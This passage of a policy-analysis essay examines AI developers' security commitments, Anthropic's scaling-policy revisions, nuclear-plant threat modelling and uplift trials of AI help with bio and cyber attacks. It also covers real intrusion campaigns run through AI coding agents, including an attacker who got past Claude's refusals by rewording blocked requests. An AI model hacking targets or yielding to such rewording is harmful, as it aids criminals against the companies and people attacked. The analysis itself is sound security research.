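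Critics also objected at the time that organised criminals, who remained in scope, may work through an employee's account, as Lapsus$ did. A defence that cannot withstand a dishonest employee may not withstand an outsider who has that employee's password. A company can partly distinguish the two cases, because a stolen account may show unusual activity and the real employee may notice. Still, the exclusion makes the promise about criminals harder to believe.

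They also pointed out that ASL-3 would apply until a model reached the next threshold. By then, the model might be able to do much of an AI researcher's work, and a rival or a criminal group could use a stolen copy to speed up its own research. Anthropic's point about sabotage does not address this risk, because a model that might carry out sabotage can also be worth stealing.

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic changed the March wording because it could not meet it. The public record does not settle this. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that it did not want to keep, or it may have reconsidered the threat while preparing for the release. It had also not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes activating ASL-3 as a precaution that let the company refine the safeguards before it needed them.

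Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons publicly, but its version history calls it "a minor revision", so someone who read only that description would have had little reason to look for the new definitions. A separate dispute that month concerned an older promise about ASL-4, the next set of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned that promise before releasing Claude Opus 4. In March, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to define tests for each level in advance, saying that it added unnecessary complexity.

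Some of the safeguards still worked against the excluded insiders. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission then expired. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying a 2-terabyte model, for example, would take a little over two hours at 2 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 20 megabits a second. Such a limit slows anyone who steals weights over the network, whatever their job or employer. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

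The exclusion meant that Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that it would stop an engineer from stealing the model, though an engineer would not necessarily have been able to steal it.

### Versions 3.0 to 3.4

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the lists of thieves in and out of scope. It had come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid. Version 3.0 instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each level of danger, and which attackers that argument should cover. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to doing alone.

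| Model's ability | Attackers the industry should withstand | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals, fairly small teams and opportunistic thieves | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Help with new ones | Well-funded and well-staffed groups, probably with security near SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use |
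| Automate AI research | Users and thieves backed by leading states, and any insider up to the chief executive | Research new security methods, keep central logs of AI development, and search them for suspicious behaviour |

A further threshold treats the model itself as a possible saboteur.

The last row of the table covers the insiders excluded in May 2025, but in the column of recommendations. Anthropic thinks that a developer whose model can automate AI research should be able to show that even malicious staff with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes looking for such people in the logs but does not guarantee that it will stop them. For current models, version 3.4 neither repeats nor withdraws the May 2025 exclusion, which is now mentioned only in the changelog. The footnote that defined the two kinds of insider is gone, and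 the company keeps the protections it designed under the exclusion.

The later versions changed the attackers only slightly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing as its example of a group seeking new weapons, and covered only harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3, in May, changed the example to a well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist, and covered harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 dealt with other matters, mainly how to measure the automation of research and who reviews the company's reports.

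In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic made one change that treats staff as a possible source of leaks. It had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted copies to the rest, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December 2026.

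The rewrite also introduced a different kind of exclusion. Anthropic recommends SL4 against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, although the 2025 list of thieves had included corporate spies. The reasoning is that a rival under the same rules would have to guard a stolen model as carefully as its owner did. This would work only if the regime could detect a company that broke the rules.

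Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy partly because of the limits on what a single company can achieve. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. It said that defining its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued that if one careful developer paused development to build better defences while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

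Anthropic makes stronger commitments in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their protection. Otherwise, defence against a leading state's best hackers remains a recommendation.

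### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced the same choice since the 1970s, when it began setting the design basis threat, the attack that commercial nuclear plants must be able to repel. Its regulations describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may strike from several directions at once. An employee may help them, either by only passing on information or by joining in the violence. The regulations also cover an insider acting without outside help, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret.

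The definition also determines how guards are tested. At least once every three years, a mock attacking force with abilities based on the design basis threat tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The guards know roughly when the exercise will happen, but they have to stop people who move and shoot like the attacker defined in the rules.

The rules explicitly exempt nuclear plant owners from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. When the NRC updated the rules in 2007, it also declined to require guards to defend plants against hijacked airliners, and left that to the military and other federal agencies. A plant can therefore pass its test while remaining open to attack by a foreign army, and the public knows who is responsible for defending against such an attack.

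In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had strengthened the threat by adding attackers, weapons and larger vehicle bombs. It described the result as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against under existing law, a criterion based at least as much on the defender as on the attacker.

In its 2006 report *Nuclear Power Plants*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC reached this result. It found the process generally logical and well defined. Trained staff studied the abilities terrorists had demonstrated and then recommended changes, and the final number of attackers largely followed their advice. But the staff also sent draft recommendations to the nuclear industry, and changed some of them after the industry objected to some of the weapons.

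NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not show that this was false, but it criticized the process for making it look as though the NRC had based the changes on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against, instead of on the threat. GAO also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. It recommended that the commissioners adopt such criteria, and that a different office collect the industry's comments so that the people estimating the threat would not also be negotiating over it.

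### Drawing the line at what defenders can afford

The nuclear case shows why it is difficult to tell whether cost influenced a threat model. An analyst might remove a weapon from the list because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because guards cannot stop it, and the resulting list is the same. Readers can tell which reason applied only if someone recorded the threat estimate before the defenders commented on it.

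Anthropic's May 2025 change is ambiguous in the same way. All its published reasons concern the threat, but the change came eight days before the standard first applied, and it removed a group that is difficult to defend against. Stopping a researcher who works with the weights every day may require a colleague to inspect every command, or computers with no internet connection, and either would slow research. The standard had anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of staff would work on security, and the figure at the release was 5.2 percent. That figure is weak evidence for either explanation, because it fits both a company doing as much as its resources allowed and one that judged that the threat required no more.

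The 2026 rewrite is much clearer because Anthropic openly gives cost and feasibility as reasons. Its policy lists the attackers it thinks the industry should withstand in one column and its own plans in the next, so readers can see the gap. In this respect, the rewrite is closer to what GAO wanted than the 2025 lists were. But Anthropic writes both columns, and it could still make the gap look smaller by lowering its estimate of the attackers.

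The argument for stating which attackers a developer can afford to defend against starts from the fact that every defender has a limit, as the Defense Science Board accepted for military systems. Williams and Freund apply a similar argument to Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development if it could not protect a model adequately. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, use an escape clause while arguing that its models added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, although they first reacted badly to Anthropic's change and still worry that it makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely.

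A promise that a company cannot keep can also distort the evidence about how dangerous its models are. If declaring a model dangerous forces the company to buy defences it cannot afford, it has a reason to conclude that the model is not dangerous yet. Williams and Freund report this as one of the arguments for the rewrite. Promising less weakens that incentive, and an accurate account of the danger may be more useful than a strict rule that nobody expects to apply.

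The opposing argument is that an ambitious promise can expand what a company is able to do. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with pushing it to build better filters, and after committing to the ASL-3 safeguards, it found them feasible at reasonable cost. It might never have built them if its 2023 policy had required only what was convenient at the time. Other developers also copied Anthropic's framework, and Williams and Freund fear that they will now copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

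On balance, a stated standard that a company can meet is better than a stricter one it will abandon or an unstated one that nobody can check. But this is true only if the company estimates the threat without regard to its budget and says who should deal with the attackers its standard does not cover. The NRC can leave foreign armies to the American armed forces, but AI companies have no such arrangement for a foreign intelligence service that wants their model weights. Anthropic's recommendations make the industry as a whole responsible for defending against that attacker, though the industry has no army or common security service.

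A published limit on which attackers a company defends against also needs revising as attackers improve. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found in September 2026 that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The 2025 standard excluded only about ten non-state groups, because Anthropic thought so few could build new attacks with a state's resources behind them. If lone criminals can now match some of that skill, a rule that sorts thieves by sophistication may force Anthropic to choose between excluding far more people than it intended and defending against attacks it had meant to leave out.

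Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with its reasoning about each threat and the safeguards in place. It still judges its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. The gap in the contractors' filters had lasted eleven months when Anthropic made it public.

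## Measuring what a model adds for novices and experts

The thresholds in company frameworks depend on how much a model would help a novice or an expert cause serious harm. Test questions can show what information a model can provide, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. An uplift trial measures the help more directly. Researchers recruit people who represent a class of attacker, give some the model and the rest ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

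Researchers randomly assign people to the groups, because otherwise the group with the model might contain more capable people. The group without the model shows how many people would have succeeded anyway. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants use it. The same model can therefore produce a large uplift in one trial and none in another with different participants.

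### Odds and probabilities

A widely quoted result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance without it, then:

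odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.7 raises the odds to 1.175, which is a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or 54 percent. The model would therefore make 2.7 times as many people succeed. The same odds ratio would give a different multiple for an easier or harder task.

| Success without the model | Success at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
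|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The Transformer news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* said that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That figure would be roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded.

### Written instructions and laboratory work

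The participants in the UK AISI study wrote instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. UK AISI scores these protocols on a ten-point scale, and any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential part. It had some protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic. The confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing the AI group with the internet group runs from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, this interval would correspond to a success rate of 41 to 66 percent with AI. The report covers models released up to October 2025 and deliberately doesn't identify them.

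In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether novices could do the physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

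Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 participants access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

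The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, including 69 percent against 55 percent in growing cells, but these differences were not significant either. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI may therefore have helped people start the tasks and make more progress without helping them finish.

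Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 25 percent, and about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished instead of four. The more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. A model can write most of a protocol, but in the laboratory the participant has to carry out every step and notice when something goes wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how the work should look.

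A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), supports this explanation. It gave biology novices tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

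The age of the models also matters, especially when comparing these results with earlier ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the main trials since 2023. A RAND trial with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023 found no significant improvement in plans for a biological attack. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found a mild uplift at most. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 1.70-fold. The trend is suggestive at best, because Anthropic's trial had only eight to ten people in each group and the trials differed in design.

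There is stronger evidence that weaknesses in the 2025 models held back the novices in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task they examined, participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the physical work. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 participants in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

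But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. The new analysis found that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the physical work could have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent). People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

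Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also answer badly worded questions better, which would especially help novices. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026. However, better advice does not always lead to a finished experiment, and only another laboratory trial with people could measure how often it does.

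### Trials of attack plans and hacking

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model. In it, 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks but did not carry them out. For three of the four areas, participants had to have taken at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. One group wrote plans with the model, another wrote them without it, and a third wrote them without it and then revised them with it on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

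The researchers counted an improvement as uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that a repeat test no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

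The rule reduces false alarms, but it can also miss real help. A model that is excellent at correcting existing plans but no use for writing new ones would not count as providing uplift, even though an attacker may well already have a plan. In the chemical part of the trial, the model improved some practical aspects of existing plans but not their science, so the finding was no confirmed uplift.

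The trial also shows that expert-level answers are not enough to establish uplift. Depending on the subject, graders rated between 19 and 69 percent of the plans written with the model as at least equal to an expert's teaching. Yet in three of the four subjects, the researchers could not confirm that people wrote better plans with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a RAND trial that UK AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with AI models that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the exercises were complete, multi-step attacks, and most differences between the two groups in completing them were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder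 attacks with or without AI, so those exercises could reveal little about uplift.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished an exercise were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast, but these differences in speed were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most at the start of an attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

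The trial tested the models with at least some safeguards in place. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times. An attacker who could get around the refusals, or who used a model without them, might have gained more. Hong and colleagues had turned the filters off, so the two trials measured different things even apart from their subjects. The hacking trial also measured how novices perform in exercises, not what criminals achieve with AI in real attacks.

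### What a null result leaves open

When a result is not statistically significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a substantial one. In the laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, the upper end of that interval would mean that AI raised it to about 17 percent.

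The trial would have been large enough if more people had succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

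Active Site, which ran the trial, reasonably concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". After the trial, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models in this setting, but weak evidence against a twofold one.

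Much smaller trials can rule out very little. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group, nobody can do the task without the model, and each person with the model has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The usual two-sided test would find a significant difference only if at least five of the ten people with the model succeeded, which would happen about 3 percent of the time. The trial would miss the model's effect the other 97 percent of the time.

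The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a small trial. The trial tested whether an unreleased version of the Beam model helped novices more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The report acknowledges the small sample, a notable outlier and the lack of statistical significance, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

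If the outlier did far better than the other participants, that may be the most important result, because one capable person may be enough to cause a disaster. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search, because the difference between two equally helpful models would be zero.

### Whom the participants represent

Even a large and precise trial measures uplift only for people like its participants. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone for a fixed number of hours and were paid by the hour. They could not email anyone, post questions online or study the subject at home. A determined attacker could keep going for a year, ask a friend with a biology degree or pay for help. A group could also divide the work between someone good at using AI and someone good with their hands.

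Some of the conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and did not need to hide what they were doing. The researchers also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Participants may also use a model less skilfully than an attacker with months to practise. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. UK AISI, however, reports that in its laboratory studies, people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison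 shows whether practice helps, because people chose how much to use the model. Both struggling participants and the most determined ones may have asked more questions.

Researchers also can't learn much about the most capable participants from the average result. People who attempt an attack select themselves, and they may be more persistent or skilled than the average recruit who answered an advertisement and met the entry requirements. If so, researchers may be testing the wrong part of the population, even if every participant counts as a novice.

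Trained experts differ from students in more than persistence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with problems. In the hacking trial, by contrast, novices gained more, but the evidence is weak. The pattern may also depend on the task, because a novice can follow a model's advice when it is reliable, but only someone with training will notice if it is often wrong.

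### Different distances from harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains these differences with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. A criminal group, an expert and a state each start with some of these resources. AI supplies some of the rest, and the danger depends on what the actor still lacks.

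Suppose a harmful project needs ten capabilities. A novice has two, and a specialist with a laboratory has nine. A model supplies five, including the one the specialist lacks. The novice now has at most seven and still cannot finish the project, but the specialist can. A trial with novices would show a large uplift if it measured intermediate steps and none if it measured finished projects. In either case, it would not show that the specialist had become dangerous, because it tested only novices.

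The same model can add little risk in one person's hands and a great deal in another's. CSIS gives the example of researchers who used AI in 2026 to design the complete genetic sequences of viruses that infect bacteria. They needed expert knowledge, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so a novice could hardly have repeated it. A well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider would be better placed to do so. Similarly, AI cannot give an individual the uranium or factory needed to make nuclear weapons, but it might help a state that already has both.

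Picturing an attacker's obstacles as a gate, like setting a strict skill limit in an attack tree, ignores gradual changes in the chance of success. It also ignores differences between obstacles, since a model that provides excellent explanations cannot make up for a lack of materials. The picture still leads to a practical recommendation from CSIS, which wants the US government to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model, and to record which obstacles remain.

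### The case for testing novices, and against stopping there

It makes sense to start with novices because they far outnumber experts, so a model that made them dangerous would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Researchers can also recruit enough of them for a meaningful trial. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, inexperience is a weak protection, and developers need to keep checking whether novices can overcome it.

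A large uplift for novices could also matter for public safety. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey about the laboratory trial, in which forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. That result is hypothetical, but the prediction suggests that they saw novices as a substantial part of the risk.

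Gupta and colleagues go further and argue for leaving experts out, because experts can already plan an attack without AI and including them would mistake existing ability for uplift, inflating the result. They also argue that most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model creates new attackers, which evaluators cannot learn by testing experts.

The argument about inflation is wrong for a randomised trial of experts. The experts without the model would have the same ability as those with it, so comparing the two groups would remove the effect of that ability from the result. Researchers can analyse experts and novices separately, as Aguirre and colleagues did with their two skill groups, because an average across both could be hard to interpret.

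The argument about policy is sounder, but it applies only to thresholds for novices. OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds for experts or well-funded teams, and a developer cannot use tests on students to show that a model stays below those. A model may also give an expert who can already plan an attack more speed, more reliability or the ability to attempt something worse.

Whether novices or experts matter more depends partly on how many of each there are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of causing a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 novices. The expected number of disasters rises by 0.9. If the model also raises the chance for each of 50 experts from 2 to 6 percent, the expected number rises by another 2. The experts add more risk even though their chances only tripled while the novices' rose tenfold. If there were 50,000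 novices instead, they would add 4.5, more than the experts. Nobody has good figures for how many people in either group would make an attempt, so a developer has little basis for ignoring either one.

METR says trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices because expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous uses needs more oversight. Even the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR proposes running detailed trials about twice a year, using cheaper tests for models released in between, and starting pilot trials with experts now.

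A study can measure how much time a model saves instead of whether people succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast. A trial that recorded only whether people had reached that level after eight hours could have missed the difference. The same approach could measure how much faster a trained biologist or hacker works with AI on a harmless task. That study would also need a group without AI, because comparing two models shows only how much more the newer one helps than the older.

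## Low-skilled attackers using AI agents

In an uplift trial, everyone attempts the same task in a limited time. Real criminals can choose easy targets and move on when they fail, so a trial may be a poor guide to what they achieve. Since 2025, investigators have studied several intrusions in which one person or a small group left much of the work to AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out long series of steps on their own.

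Many threat models assume that a low-skilled attacker can do little damage, and these cases test that assumption. Security professionals call such attackers "script kiddies" because they run tools that other people wrote, and the Defense Science Board put them in its lowest tier.

### Fourteen companies and a résumé

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) has the most detailed evidence about an apparent novice. The attacker had broken into a server and was using it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner copied his files and gave them to OALABS, a group of security researchers, which found records of more than 1,000 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

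Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave only vague orders to look into a target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote software to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. It also wrote a report on each successful attack, estimating what the stolen data might be worth.

The researchers concluded that Claude supplied much of the technical ability he appeared to lack. He also carelessly asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, and later revealed his home internet address. His vague orders and carelessness don't prove that he was a novice, since an expert who trusts an agent may also give it short orders, and a good hacker may be bad at hiding. But an expert would probably have shown more knowledge somewhere in 1,000 sessions.

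The agents' safeguards hardly slowed him. Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one, and he usually got help after rewording them. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, and there is no proof in the logs that he made any. OALABS notes that the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old, although they were newer than those in RAND's hacking trial. He had copied his Claude installation from a software developer's server, so he probably paid nothing for it.

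### A hundred companies for $5,000

A larger campaign became public in October 2026. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 control panels that apparent criminals had left open on the internet. The panels ran Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents towards a goal set by its user. Fourteen of the panels, with over 1,100 projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-language operation that mainly attacked online shops.

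A Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), attributes a hacking campaign to one person, whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. NorForge estimated that the AI models, apparently a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, cost about $5,000, or $50 per success.

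A successful intrusion typically took the agents 23 hours. A hundred such intrusions would take 2,300 hours, not counting failed attempts, which is more than a year's work for one person working eight hours a day.

Breaking into a company's website does not necessarily give an attacker control of the company's other systems. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken overall.

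The operator's skill is also unclear. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) puts the technical ability of the people behind these panels close to zero, because they left the panels unprotected and some gave orders as crude as "fetch credit cards". But Snorre found signs that the Chinese-language operation used software to check that each shop accepted orders, then automatically gave the shops to its agents as targets. Someone had to set that up, perhaps with AI's help, so the campaign is better evidence of what an attacker can do with $5,000 than of what a novice can do.

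The agents sometimes did skilled work. In one case they found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched for related systems and reported breaking into one after hours of trial and error. Snorre told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff". Sanabria points out that most of the weaknesses were basic and about 90 percent of attempts failed. Both descriptions can be true, because an attacker with 1,200 targets can accept a high failure rate.

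### Earlier campaigns

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code both to get advice on and to carry out a campaign of data theft and extortion across several sectors.

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's security researchers described the attacker as "low-to-medium-skilled", according to The Record. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the attacker relied on weak passwords and had limited success against well-protected systems. AI let the attacker go after far more targets, but apparently didn't help much in attacking harder ones.

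Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case involving harder work, in which a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers, and gained access to at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software and worked on at least four sites. The activist also built a public search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement. The month-long campaign used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

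Anthropic presents this case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers. That may be right, but the activist built a custom scanning program and managed a team of agents, and may already have been a good programmer. The report does not establish what this person could have done without AI.

### Four changes that a class combines

People often use "low-skilled" as shorthand for an attacker who is also slow, has few targets and gives up easily. AI can change each of these traits separately.

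| Attacker | Evidence of the attacker's own skill | Known victims | Clearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in the OALABS logs | Little: vague orders and poor concealment | At least 14 companies | Skill |
| Chinese-language operator | Mixed: unprotected panels, but an automated supply of targets | More than 100 companies | Number of targets, persistence |
| Firewall attacker | Low to medium, according to Amazon | More than 600 devices | Number of targets |
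| French-speaking activist | Unclear: built custom tools with AI | At least 14 organisations | Number of targets, possibly skill |
| Russian-speaking extortionists | Enough to correct the agent when its commands failed | Seven organisations | Speed |

The last case is from eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. An analyst at Gambit, the security company that investigated the attacks, estimated that AI made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster by removing some manual work. That speedup gives defenders less time to respond, but it is modest compared with one person attacking 1,200 sites.

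Attackers can become much more dangerous to an ordinary company by reaching more targets, even if they become no more skilled. Sanabria recalls that the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had collected more than 100,000 working passwords but had time to use only one other set before their arrest, so most of the potential victims were safe.

In a hypothetical example, attackers try one online shop in 1,000 each year and succeed one time in 12, so a shop's yearly risk of a successful attack is 1 in 12,000. If AI agents let them try one shop in ten with the same success rate, the risk rises to 1 in 120. A red team that attacked the shop before and after this change would get the same result, because it measures how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it.

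Persistence can make each attempt more likely to succeed. An agent that searches for 23 hours may find a forgotten page that a person who stops after two hours would miss. Skill matters when more searching wouldn't be enough, for example when a path requires writing new attack software.

### When skill is for rent

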